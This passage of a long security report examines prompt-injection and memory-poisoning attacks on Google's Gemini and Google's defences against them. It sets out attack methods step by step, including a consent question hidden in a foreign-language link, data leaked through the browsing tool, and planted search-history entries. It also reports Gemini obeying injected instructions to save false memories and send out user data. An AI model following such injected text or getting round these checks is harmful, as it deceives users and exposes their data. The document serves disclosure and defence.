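Google's blog post *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (13 June 2025) explains the defences in more detail. It covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, and describes five layers that act at different stages of a request. According to Nassi and colleagues, these layers were either missing or ineffective when they ran their attacks.

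Content classifiers act first, scanning emails, files and other material for malicious instructions before Gemini uses it. Google built these separate models from its collection of known vulnerabilities and attack examples, and was still rolling them out in June 2025. Gemini leaves out any malicious material and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if everything the request refers to is malicious.

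A classifier could stop a memory write by removing the hidden instruction before Gemini reads it. Delaying the action doesn't help the attacker at this stage, because the instruction is in the document from the start. But the classifier has to recognise the attack, and an attacker can keep rewording it until a version gets through. The instruction then stays in the conversation unless Google scans the conversation again. Google may do so, since its help page for Workspace administrators lists a warning for cases where "a conversation contains malicious instructions". It is unclear whether Google also scans Gemini's own answers, where Rehberger's instruction reappeared.

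Google has relied on this layer to protect memory at least once. When SafeBreach reported a later attack that planted a memory, Google responded with an improved classifier.

In the next layer, Google surrounds the content Gemini reads with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in that content. Google calls this "security thought reinforcement". A diagram in the post also shows an extra reasoning step that can block a response the classifiers have allowed.

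Reminders could stop an immediate memory write, since a user who asks for a summary hasn't asked Gemini to save anything. Their effect on a delayed write depends partly on whether Google repeats them in later turns, which it doesn't specify. If Google attaches reminders only to incoming content, it would not have added one when Rehberger typed "yes", because no new document arrived then. Even with a new reminder, the model would have to work out that the "yes" was about Einstein.

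Google's controls on links and images act on the finished answer. Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses. Google also checks links against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with a short notice. These controls help close the kind of route Rehberger used to take data out of Bard in 2023. They can't stop a memory write, which needs neither a link nor an image, but they might limit what a planted entry can do later, for example by removing a link to a phishing site. The Kickstarter promotion that Nassi and colleagues imagined would probably get through, because Kickstarter is a legitimate site.

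User confirmation happens after the model requests an action and before Google's software carries it out. It is the layer best suited to protecting memory, because it can still work after an attack has evaded the classifiers and manipulated the model. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's calendar events, and Gemini shows the details of the three it finds and asks the user to confirm. Google says that "certain actions" require confirmation, but it doesn't list them or mention saving a memory.

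A confirmation check would protect memory less well if users could approve an entry by replying in the chat. An attacker could then try to pass off an answer to another question as approval, as Rehberger did.

The last layer is a notice to the user that Google has blocked an attack, with a link to a help article. It appears only after another defence has worked, so it can't prevent a memory write. If an attack did write to memory, the user would see only Gemini's ordinary notice that it had saved something.

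### How much did training the model help?

Google also trained Gemini itself to recognise and ignore injected instructions, a process it calls model hardening. In May 2025, Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, published test results for Gemini 2.5, then its newest model family. Those results are now old, but Google's later posts about these defences include no comparable figures.

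In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini with invented conversations in which the user had revealed something private, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event that contained the attacker's instructions. The attack counted as successful only if Gemini called the right tool and passed on the correct information. The researchers tested the model alone, without the other defences in Google's products.

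They used three automated methods to find wording that worked across many conversations:

- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) writes many versions of an instruction in ordinary language, drops the weak ones and develops the rest.
- Actor-Critic has one model write the instruction and another suggest improvements, based on how close the target came to obeying.
- Beam Search adds random pieces of text to an instruction and keeps those that make success more likely.

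The table shows the success rate of the best instruction that each method found.

| Where the instruction was hidden | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

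Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average of the six drops in percentage points. The drops varied widely. Beam Search almost stopped working, while TAP stayed nearly as effective in the calendar test. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the training did little to protect an unfamiliar tool against the strongest attack.

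None of the published tests involved a memory write, and Google hasn't said whether it trained Gemini on attacks against the memory tool. If it didn't, the calendar results are probably the better guide. A memory attack could be easier in one respect, because the attacker in these tests had to make Gemini copy out a number that the attacker didn't know, whereas Rehberger wrote out the facts he wanted Gemini to save. His attack was harder in another respect, because the instruction had to last until the user's next message. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only attacks that take effect in a single turn.

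A simple warning worked better than the training in the researchers' only direct comparison of the two. After the outside content, they added an instruction not to reveal private information. This cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and to 6.2% on the specially trained Gemini 2.5. An explanation of prompt injection placed before the content helped only slightly.

The result somewhat supports Google's use of reminders, but this warning would not protect memory, because saving a false age doesn't reveal anything private. Google's reminders are broader, since they tell the model to keep to the user's task. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suited their simple tests too well and would do worse against more complex attacks.

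The researchers found that old attacks can make a new defence look stronger than it is. A set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Once the researchers tailored attacks to Gemini 2.5, TAP reached the much higher rates in the table. Google's tests after the calendar-invitation study started from that study's prompts, so they could have had the same weakness unless the variations were designed to get around the new defences.

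Newer models are not automatically safer either. Shi and colleagues had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that its general abilities improved much faster than its resistance to injection. Some models that were better at following instructions were easier to attack. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges that no model is completely immune and says the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. A highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash had cost less than $10 to develop.

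### The policy engine of April 2026

By April 2026, Google was describing a continuous process for finding and blocking new attacks. According to Gavish, who works on Google's generative AI security team, the company collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools, the VRP and public reports. Staff reproduce each one, check whether they already know about it, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to a team. The results go into a central vulnerability catalogue. Rehberger had reported his attack to Google and published it, so it should qualify for the catalogue, but Gavish doesn't name individual attacks.

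Google then uses a system called Simula to generate variations on each attack. It trains its classifiers on some of this synthetic data and keeps the rest for testing. Gavish writes that the new workflow has "boosted synthetic data generation by 75%". The figure measures Google's production of attack examples, not the share of attacks it blocks.

Gavish says that model hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks, but gives no rates. Google can measure them, because it simulates attacks on Workspace apps such as Gmail and Docs with and without a particular defence and compares the results. Publishing those comparisons would let outsiders judge how well each defence works.

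The central policy engine is probably the most useful part of the new system for protecting memory. It is software that applies fixed rules about user confirmation, links and tool chaining (using one tool after another). A rule might prevent Gemini from sending an email after it has read a stranger's document. Unlike a classifier, such a rule doesn't have to recognise the attacker's wording. Staff can also change a rule by editing a configuration, which is quicker than retraining a model.

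Google could presumably use the engine to require confirmation for every memory write, or to block writes after Gemini has read outside content, but Gavish never mentions memory writes. That may be partly because the post is about Gemini in Workspace, and Workspace accounts did not have saved info in early 2025. This doesn't explain why Google also left memory writes out of its June 2025 post, which covered the Gemini app.

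### A rule for memory writes

In the paper that carries Google's statement, Nassi and colleagues also proposed that Gemini should not update saved info after using a tool that brings in outside data. They call this control flow integrity, a term from software security for ensuring that a program follows only permitted sequences of steps. Google's software would check what Gemini had already done in the conversation, so it wouldn't need to decide whether a document was malicious.

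The rule could have stopped Rehberger's attack. Gemini had already read his document when he typed "yes", so Google's software would have refused to save the facts however he had worded the instruction. But the rule would have to last longer than Gemini's original guard, which seems to have expired after one turn, and cover uploaded files even if Gemini can read them without calling a tool. The researchers don't say whether it does either.

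They also suggest preventing Gemini from chaining tools within a single run of the model. That could stop a document from making Gemini save a memory immediately, but it would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, which took effect on the next turn.

Shi and colleagues tested another approach that could help with delayed attacks. A separate model receives the user's request and Gemini's proposed response, but not the outside content, and flags the response as a likely attack if it doesn't fit the request. Saving a user's age after a question about Einstein should look suspicious if the checking model receives the question as well as the "yes". However, the classifiers they tested had only moderate success, and a fixed rule would be more predictable.

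In their general description of control flow integrity, Nassi and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm the action, but for saved info they describe blocking the update altogether. Confirmation, which Rehberger had also recommended on Embrace The Red, seems better here because it would still allow legitimate requests. Most people probably ask Gemini to remember something only occasionally, so one extra click would be little trouble.

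Google's principles may explain why it hasn't announced such a check. In its May 2025 white paper on AI agents, Google recommends explicit confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant payments and changing security settings. A saved fact that the user can delete seems minor by comparison. But in the same paper, Google tells developers to consider what would stop a stored injection from causing lasting harm.

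In the white paper, Google also recommends limiting an agent's powers to those the current task requires. For example, an agent helping with creative writing should not be able to delete files. This principle would support a stricter rule on memory writes, since Gemini doesn't need to save memories while it summarises a document.

Google does not appear to have said since then whether the Gemini app asks users to confirm a new memory. As of May 2026, Google told users on its prompt injection help page that Gemini may block suspicious content or leave it out of an answer, but it didn't mention saved info. The app may have protections that Google hasn't documented. After Google's 2025 changes, Yair found that simple delayed instructions to control a smart home failed every time, and he suspected that Gemini's long-term features had a separate, stricter check.

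Google has written more openly about memory poisoning in its products for software developers. *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, Google Cloud's guide to a service that gives developers' agents long-term memory, defines memory poisoning as the storage of false information that an agent may then act on in future sessions. Google recommends using Model Armor, a security product, to inspect prompts sent to the memory store, and testing the agent with simulated attacks. If an agent can affect important outside systems, Google also recommends strict access controls and human review of the actions that affect them. It doesn't tell developers to have users approve each new memory.

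Another Google tool, Gemini CLI, does require approval. It lets programmers use Gemini from a command line. Gemini CLI's *Auto Memory* describes an experimental feature that searches past sessions for facts and preferences worth keeping. The feature puts each proposed memory in an inbox, and Gemini CLI can't use the memory in later sessions until the user approves it.

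## Which later attacks reached Gemini's stored information, and how did Google respond?

Google has not described an approval inbox like this for the Gemini app, where in 2025 a spoken "yes" was enough to save a false memory. The SafeBreach researcher Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the calendar-invitation attacks, discovered this while testing the defences Google had added in response to them. He reported the new attack on 17 August 2025, and SafeBreach published it on 3 June 2026. Earlier in 2025, Tenable had found ways to read a user's saved info and to tamper with the search history Gemini used to personalise its answers.

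### A way in through notifications

Gemini on Android can read a user's notifications aloud and reply to them. Other people write much of the text in those notifications, and Yair found that Gemini would follow instructions in it. An attacker could therefore deliver instructions through any app that sends notifications, including WhatsApp, Slack and text messaging apps. The Hacker News points out that Gemini doesn't have this feature on iPhones or the web. The attack could therefore only start on an Android phone.

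The victim had less to do than in Rehberger's attack, which began with uploading a document. Here they only had to ask Gemini to read their messages, as someone might while driving. Gemini also automatically turns on the microphone after asking a question, which makes a quick reply likely.

Yair first tried plain delayed tool invocation, using injected text to tell Gemini to open a smart window the next time the user said "yes" or "thanks". Gemini refused in every attempt. It later opened the window when he asked directly, and also when the injected text made it ask openly whether he wanted the window open and he said "yes".

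Yair inferred that a security check compares the user's last message with Gemini's last output. For example, a "yes" makes sense as permission to open a window if Gemini has just asked about the window. But he could only observe Gemini from the outside, and the same behaviour could come from a separate program or from the way Google trained the model. Google does not appear to have confirmed his account. Kaspersky presents the check as an established fact, while The Hacker News describes it as Yair's interpretation.

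If Yair is right, Google had made Gemini considerably harder to exploit. The newer check should have blocked Rehberger's attack, because his victim said "yes" to a question about Einstein. An attacker now had to get a question about the action itself into Gemini's answer without the user noticing.

### How one "yes" answered two questions

In Yair's solution, which he calls Fake Context Alignment, Gemini asks two questions at once, one for the security check and one for the user. He found two ways to keep the user from understanding the first question. One was to have Gemini ask it in a language the user doesn't speak, so that it sounds like a glitch. The other was to put it in the text of a link, which Gemini skips when it reads an answer aloud.

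To plant a memory, he combined them:

1. The attacker sends a message that contains the instructions.
2. The user asks Gemini to read their notifications, which brings the instructions into the conversation.
3. Gemini ends its answer with a silent question, written in Chinese inside a link, about whether to remember that the user's name is Danny. It then asks aloud, in English, whether that was all the user needed.
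4. The user says "yes" to the English question. Gemini treats this as permission to save the name.

The attack works best on someone who isn't looking at the phone, because the Chinese link is visible on the screen and a user who reads Chinese would understand it. The attacker also has to guess which languages the victim doesn't know, although that is usually easy. SafeBreach published a video of the memory attack but no success rate, so its reliability is as uncertain as that of Rehberger's attack.

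### What Gemini stored

The false name was as harmless as Rehberger's claim that the user was 102 years old, but it mattered because the calendar attacks had never produced a saved memory. If Google protected long-term features with a stricter check, as Yair suspected, a "yes" in conversation was enough to pass that check too.

Yair used the same method to create a recurring task that made Gemini read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. This could be more useful to an attacker than a false name because the task would bring new notifications into a conversation each day without the user asking, and any of them could contain another injection. SafeBreach demonstrated creating the task but not such a follow-up attack.

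Gemini keeps its long-term memory in the user's account, not on the phone. An entry planted through an Android notification can therefore affect Gemini's answers on the same person's tablet, computer or smart speaker, and replacing the phone would not remove it. SafeBreach presents this spread as a consequence of how the memory works and doesn't describe testing it on a second device.

Kaspersky gives the example of a message sent to someone's phone that affects an assistant handling corporate email on another device. This would work only if the person used the same account for both and that work account had the memory feature. Kaspersky also writes that the attack could plant commands in long-term memory. This is plausible, but it goes beyond the published demonstration, because the entry SafeBreach describes was a name.

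### Google's response

According to SafeBreach, Google acknowledged the vulnerabilities and began fixing them as a high priority. On 14 November 2025, 89 days after the report, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated both the notification injections and the delayed actions. SafeBreach then waited more than six months to publish.

Google gave Yair's report a high priority after rating Rehberger's memory attack low, but this may not mean it changed its mind about memory attacks. Yair's report also covered opening windows, streaming video of the victim over Zoom and faking messages from people the victim trusts. Any of these could explain the high priority, and Google has not published a separate rating for the false memory. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* calls the vulnerability critical, without citing a rating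 from Google.

Google made the change on its own servers, so users didn't need to install anything. SafeBreach lists no CVE number, the identifier security teams usually use to track a software flaw. A company that relies on those numbers could easily have missed both the problem and the fix.

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (November 2026) that memory poisoning is still demonstrated mainly by researchers and that attackers don't yet use it widely. That fits with Yair's technique, which has not been used in any known real attack, though the companies in Microsoft's study had already tried something similar.

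### What a better classifier leaves unchanged

A classifier that recognises the instructions in a notification can stop Yair's attack before Gemini asks the misleading question, so the user has nothing to approve by mistake. SafeBreach's account of the fix mentions only the classifier, though Google may have changed the consent check too without announcing it. If it didn't, a user's "yes" could still authorise a false memory whenever an attacker finds wording that the classifier misses.

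The check failed because it apparently covered everything in Gemini's answer, including a link in Chinese, while the user knew only what they had heard and understood. Google could make Gemini read link text aloud, which would expose the silent question, or have the check ignore any text that Gemini doesn't read aloud. Neither change would help if the question were spoken in a language the user didn't understand.

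The separate confirmation that Rehberger recommended would avoid both problems if Google's own software, rather than the model, generated the question in the user's language, because an injection could not then disguise the question.

SafeBreach makes the broader recommendation that companies track everything that passes between an assistant and its user, including output the user doesn't notice. It also argues that existing defences are inadequate as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and outside content, because an attacker then only has to look legitimate enough. This criticism applies to how assistants work in general, and Google could not fix the problem with a quick update.

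Attacks that plant a false memory may also be harder for a classifier to recognise than other attacks. A statement that someone is called Danny could appear in any message, whereas an instruction to send emails to a stranger is suspicious in itself. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning. Nobody outside Google appears to have published a test of the classifier that Google improved in November 2025.

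### How Gemini 3.1 Pro handled planted memories

Rehberger and Yair each planted only a few facts and said little about their effect on later answers. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues ran a larger test. They hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents, and measured how often six models stored a false memory, retrieved it in a new conversation and acted on it.

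One of the models was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran it in their own simulation of an assistant with a memory tool, not in the Gemini app. They used 500 false memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters, and another 200 meant to influence what an AI agent does, such as how it handles files. They then tested 200 memories of each kind in new conversations, half of them on related subjects and half on unrelated ones.

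| Result for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preferences and beliefs | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stored the false memory | 88.6% | 67% |
| Memory retrieved for a related request | 90% | 95% |
| Memory influenced a related request, once retrieved | 83% | 89% |
| Memory retrieved for an unrelated request | 3% | 13% |
| Memory influenced an unrelated request, once retrieved | 5% | 17% |

Rehberger's demonstration left open whether a planted memory changes what Gemini does, and these results help to answer that. It usually does when the user raises a related subject. A retrieved memory was more likely to influence a related agent task in Gemini than in any of the other five models. A false preference for a brand of drink would probably come up only when the user is shopping, which makes it harder to discover.

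The storage rates are much weaker evidence about the Gemini app. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the rates depended heavily on the surrounding software, including how it presented documents and described the memory tool. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory in a set-up modelled on ChatGPT but fewer in one modelled on Gemini. The researchers confirmed some of their attacks on the live websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, but did not report a test on Gemini's. Their attacks also relied on the model saving a memory while it processed the document, which is when the guard that Rehberger found seemed to be on.

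In tests of defences, the researchers added a simple instruction not to form memories from injections in outside content, and Gemini's storage rate fell to zero for both kinds of memory. It stayed at zero when they adapted the attack to the defence. The same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.4, which still stored 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. All the models continued to save most of what users directly asked them to remember.

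Google may already give Gemini such an instruction. It might not have stopped Yair, though, because he made the memory look like something the user had agreed to, which the attacks in this study didn't do. The study also offers some support for Google's reliance on classifiers. The best model the researchers used to scan documents scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the malicious text.

No public demonstration of a false memory in the live Gemini app appears to have followed Yair's by early December 2026.

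### Sending saved info out through the browsing tool

Tenable's attacks in 2025 took information from Gemini's memory instead of adding to it. One used Gemini's browsing tool, which fetches web pages so that the model can summarise them. Tenable wrote a prompt that made Gemini insert the user's saved info, which could include their name, job and location, into an address on Tenable's server. Gemini then fetched the page, which sent the information to the server. Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bard also sent data inside a web address.

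When Tenable first told Gemini directly to send the saved information to an outside website, Gemini treated the request as suspicious and did not comply. The researchers then used "Show thinking", a feature that displays some of Gemini's reasoning, to see how Gemini phrased its internal requests to the browsing tool. When they imitated that format, Gemini complied without asking the user for confirmation.

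Tenable's *The Trifecta*, a fuller account from September 2025, explains that Google's restrictions on images and links didn't help because they applied to what Gemini displayed, while this attack sent the data out through a tool.

Tenable appears to have typed its test prompt directly into Gemini. Tenable's server received the mock victim's information, which showed that data could get out. An attacker would also have needed a way to get the instructions into Gemini, such as a web page that the user asked it to summarise.

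Tenable rated the vulnerability as high risk. Google received the report on 16 April 2025 and said on 18 June that it had fixed the problem. Tenable confirmed the next day that its attack no longer worked. According to Tenable, Google now prevents indirect prompt injections from sending data out through browsing. Neither company has explained how the fix works. Google may, for example, have stopped Gemini from putting personal data in web addresses or limited which addresses it fetches after reading outside content.

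The leak Tenable found also undermines Google's reported reason for not fixing delayed tool invocation, which was that no known way of getting data out remained. Until June 2025, an attacker might have combined the two problems by planting a memory that told Gemini to send out new information in later conversations, much as Rehberger had done with ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that this worked on Gemini.

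### Planting searches in a user's history

Tenable's other attack on saved info started with a user's Google search history, which Gemini used to tailor some of its answers. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* describes how a website could add entries to that history.

When the victim visited the attacker's page, a script sent their browser to a Google search for a phrase the attacker had chosen. The script interrupted the search after Google had recorded it but before the results page had fully loaded, and could then repeat this with other phrases. Gemini later read the phrases as part of the victim's search history and followed the instructions they contained.

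Gemini didn't process searches that were too long or contained certain characters, so Tenable split its instructions across several searches. Adding many copies of them to the search history made the attack more reliable against people who search a lot, because the malicious entries might otherwise have got lost among the real ones.

In the demonstration, the planted searches contained an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user typed a greeting and then display a link. The link's address contained the user's saved info, which went to the attacker if the user clicked. This was another delayed instruction, but it only required Gemini to write an answer, not call a sensitive tool.

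SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* reports that Tenable's attacks needed little or no social engineering. That slightly understates what this attack required of the victim, who had to visit the attacker's website, later talk to Gemini with search personalisation on, and then click a link that appeared in reply to a greeting. These steps may be why Tenable rated it medium risk, one level below the browsing leak.

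Google paid Tenable a bounty on 10 April 2025, six days after the report, but took much longer to deal with the problem. At the start of July, it asked Tenable to delay publication by 48 hours. It was still working on the problem on 10 July, and then asked for two more weeks. Tenable published on 25 July, 112 days after its report. By then Google had rolled back the vulnerable model, and it continued to strengthen the search features against similar attacks.

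Rolling back the model stopped Gemini from following instructions in the planted searches, but it would not have removed those searches from anyone's history. Tenable also doesn't mention any change to how Google Search records an interrupted search. If websites can still add searches to a user's history, they could influence Gemini without giving it instructions. For example, a tyre company's website might add a few searches for its own brand, and Gemini could treat that brand as one of the user's interests. A classifier would be unlikely to block such ordinary phrases. Tenable didn't test this possibility, but it has become more relevant since January 2026, when Personal Intelligence began to let Gemini use data from a user's Search services.

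### Private meetings copied into a new event

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed an attack on data from a connected app, which used a calendar invitation to reveal a user's private meetings. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) explains that the attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in the event's description. When the victim asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini summarised their meetings for a particular day and put the summary in the description of a new event. It then gave the victim a harmless answer.

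Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary. The attack did not involve saved info, and it sent the information out through an ordinary calendar feature, without a suspicious link or an outside server.

Google fixed this problem too. The attack had worked even though Google had strengthened Gemini after the earlier calendar study. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said attackers could still manipulate Gemini's reasoning to get past active security warnings.

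Génération-NT's *Gemini piégé pour fuiter vos données Google Agenda* reports that Google told the press Gemini asks for explicit confirmation before it creates an event. The article doesn't make clear whether Google added this step because of Miggo's attack. A calendar event is about as easy to delete as a saved fact, so if Google considers confirmation worthwhile before creating an event, it would be reasonable to require it before saving a fact too.

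## What changed when Gemini began to use past chats by default?

On 13 August 2025, four days before Yair reported his notification attack, Google launched a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's earlier conversations without being asked. It was on by default. Asking the user to approve each new memory can't work for this feature, because there is no moment when Gemini saves one.

### The launch and the slow spread to Europe

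In its announcement, Google gave the example of a user who has talked to Gemini about a favourite comic book and later asks for a birthday party theme. Gemini might suggest a party based on a character from the comic, with food and a photo booth to match. With the version Google released in February 2025, the user would first have had to ask Gemini to recall the earlier chat.

At first, the feature worked only with the Gemini 2.5 Pro model and in "select countries" that Google didn't name. Only adults with consumer accounts could use it, according to TestingCatalog's *Google rolls out Temporary Chat in Gemini and new personalisation controls*. Press reports differed on whether free users had it too, but Google later wrote, in a post for Canadian users, that the 2025 launch was for paying subscribers.

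Google kept the setting on by default as it expanded the feature. The post announcing the feature for all users in Canada and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* give the same reason for leaving the setting on as the original announcement. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* also describes the setting as on by default.

Europe had to wait much longer than planned. 9to5Google had expected the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to follow within weeks. Europe was still excluded when Li reported the release to free users elsewhere in late February 2026, more than six months after the launch.

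It isn't clear how the default fits European law. In October 2026, Google listed Memory, its current name for past chats, among the features for which it relies on the user's consent under EU and UK data protection rules. Those rules require consent to be an active choice, so a setting that is already on would not normally count. In the same document, Google relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, for using past conversations to make answers more relevant. The wording is consistent with Google asking European users to accept something before Memory starts, or with Google treating the two uses as legally separate.

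Google's documentation has also lagged behind the product. In June 2026, 9to5Google (2026) found that Gemini Live, the voice mode, could already refer to earlier conversations, even though the settings page on Android still listed Memory as "coming soon to Live".

### Google's reason for the default, and the objections

Google says it uses past chats by default to make Gemini's answers more relevant. Roth covered the launch for The Verge in *Google’s Gemini AI will get more personalized by remembering details automatically* and asked about safeguards for people in mental or emotional distress. Google spokesperson Elijah Lawal replied that the company was constantly improving its safeguards, that learning a user's preferences was key to a personal assistant, and that easy controls were "equally crucial". This reply defends the feature in general, but it wasn't a response to the privacy complaints.

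Those complaints were mostly about consent. BetaNews' *New Temporary Chats in Gemini stops Google remembering everything* accused Google of "sneaking in" the new memory by announcing it together with temporary chats, which Gemini doesn't remember. PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, objected that users had to find the setting and turn it off themselves. It also pointed out that marketing agencies often discuss clients' confidential plans with AI assistants.

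PPC Land quotes a widely shared post by the privacy advocate Katherine Argent, who warned that the feature let Google train on people's chats by default. She confused personalisation with training, which has its own setting, Keep Activity.

Argent still had a point, because the past-chats feature works only when Keep Activity is on. Anyone who wanted Gemini to remember them also had to let Google use their chats for training. Google began to separate the two only in November 2026, when it announced in *We’re updating controls in the Gemini app* that users would be able to keep their chat history while opting out of training.

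PPC Land also warned, with less basis, that people who had turned off activity storage might find that Google had turned it back on. Google had promised in its announcement that the setting would stay off for them, and PPC Land repeats this promise later in the same article.

Google acknowledges that, with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalise its answers. PPC Land reports objections to how much Google learns this way, but none about whether somebody else could influence what it learns.

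### Why past chats are harder to guard than saved entries

When the model calls the tool that saves an entry, Google's software can display a notice, ask the user for approval or block the save. Rehberger's and Yair's attacks both required this tool call, and both left an entry in a list the user could read.

Gemini draws its "personalised insights" directly from stored conversations, so nothing has to be saved to memory separately. Any stored conversation could be a source, including one in which Gemini summarised a stranger's document.

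Suppose the removal firm sends an email with no hidden text, thanking the user for booking a move to Leeds that the user never booked. The user asks Gemini to summarise the day's email, and Gemini accurately reports that a firm has confirmed the move. Gemini has not called the memory tool, so a guard on that tool has nothing to block. The email contains no instructions, so a classifier that looks for malicious ones may not flag it. But the stored chat now refers to the user's move to Leeds in Gemini's own words, and Gemini might later treat the move as a fact.

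This argument is based on Google's description of the feature, not on a demonstrated attack. The experiments by Rehberger, Yair, and Pulipaka and colleagues all involved a model saving an entry, so they don't measure how often a false statement would enter Gemini's memory through an ordinary summary.

One of Google's examples gives the argument some support. A user asks Gemini for summaries of non-fiction books recommended on BookTok, a community of readers on TikTok. When the user later wants something to read, Gemini suggests books with similar themes. The user chose the topic, but the later suggestions also depend on which books other people recommended. Google presents this as a benefit, and for book recommendations it usually would be.

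Mistakes that Google has already seen also support this. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on personalisation with data from connected apps, reports that the model often treats a transaction record as a completed action. For example, it may conclude from a confirmation email that the user attended an event, and miss a later cancellation. Since the model makes this mistake with genuine emails, it could also make it with a false one.

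An attacker may also find past chats less useful than saved info. Rehberger could choose the exact words of his entries, but with past chats an attacker can only get Gemini to read a statement and hope that it later treats the statement as a lasting fact about the user. Google describes the feature as remembering details that the user has shared, so Gemini may give more weight to the user's own messages than to summaries, though Google hasn't described such a rule.

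| | Saved info | Past chats |
|---|---|---|
| How information gets in | The user submits a form, or the model calls a tool | The user has a conversation that Google stores |
| Chance to ask for approval | Before the tool saves the entry | No separate save to approve |
| Attacker's control over the wording | High in Rehberger's demonstration | Probably low, because Gemini decides what matters |
| How long it lasts | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default, or until the user deletes the chat |

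The time limit offers only partial protection, because users can extend it to 36 months or turn it off. Gemini may also repeat a false detail in a new conversation, and Google would then keep that conversation for another 18 months.

Google could reduce the risk by having Gemini learn only from what users type, or by excluding any conversation in which Gemini read an email, a file or a web page. Either rule would make the feature less useful. For example, someone who often asks about gardening articles probably likes gardening, but Gemini could learn less from those chats if it had to ignore the articles. A less drastic option would be to ask users for approval before Gemini uses a new detail in later chats, as the experimental feature in Gemini CLI does.

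Because the setting is on by default, the risk extends beyond people who chose the feature to adults who have never opened the settings page. Google had partly justified its low rating of Rehberger's attack by arguing that the method didn't scale, but an attack through past chats would have many more possible victims.

### Personal Intelligence has the opposite default

Google was more cautious when it launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026. The feature adds data from Gmail, Photos and other connected apps, but according to Venkatachary, the settings for these apps are off by default. Eligible users see an invitation and can connect all, some or none of the apps.

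Google disconnected Workspace and Photos for people who had already linked them to Gemini, and they had to reconnect the apps if they wanted the new features. Some data needs further permissions. For instance, to personalise answers with Photos, a user has to turn on face grouping and identify their own face. However, once a user sets up Personal Intelligence, it is on in each new chat.

The two defaults are easy to confuse because Google put both features on one settings page. A writer for Android Central kept declining Personal Intelligence and assumed that personalisation was off. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* explains that the past-chats switch stays on even for people who tap "Not now", so Gemini still learns from their conversations although they have declined to connect their Gmail and photos.

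Keeping connected apps off until the user opts in makes sense for security, because anyone can send an email to a Gmail address. But text from strangers can reach Gemini's memory without a connected mailbox. A user might upload a contract or share a web page, and the conversation about it could become a source for later answers.

Personal Intelligence also gives Gemini more ways to reach a wrong conclusion. Venkatachary describes a person who buys heavy metal concert tickets for a brother. Gemini infers from the receipt that the buyer likes heavy metal, then suggests nearby concerts. In another example, Gemini uses an email about someone's job to identify them as a software engineer, then bases unrelated answers on that fact. Venkatachary calls this overuse of one fact "tunnel vision".

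Gemini may also miss a correction. In Venkatachary's example, a user tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak, and a week later it recommends a steakhouse. If an attacker has planted the wrong city in Gemini's memory, a user who notices might correct it in the chat and consider the problem solved, but Gemini could use the wrong city again.

Venkatachary says little about deliberate manipulation, only that Google has worked to make the system more resistant to prompt injection. The paper doesn't describe the protections or include test results. It gives much more space to accidental errors, which users will encounter far more often.

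Google has gradually offered Personal Intelligence to more people without making it automatic. It reached free accounts in the United States in March 2026, still as an opt-in, according to 9to5Google. Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* reported that in April Google extended it to paying users in most of the world and promised to include free users within weeks. Around September, Google's *Personal Intelligence* page listed the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria as exceptions.

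Opting in may now also affect advertising. In October 2026, Google changed its privacy policy to clarify that it could use information shared through Personal Intelligence to personalise ads, according to *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026). Google doesn't use the content of Gmail, Drive or Photos for targeted ads by default, but it could if users connect those apps to certain Google services. Google still says that it doesn't use chats in the Gemini app to show ads.

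### What Gemini takes from another assistant

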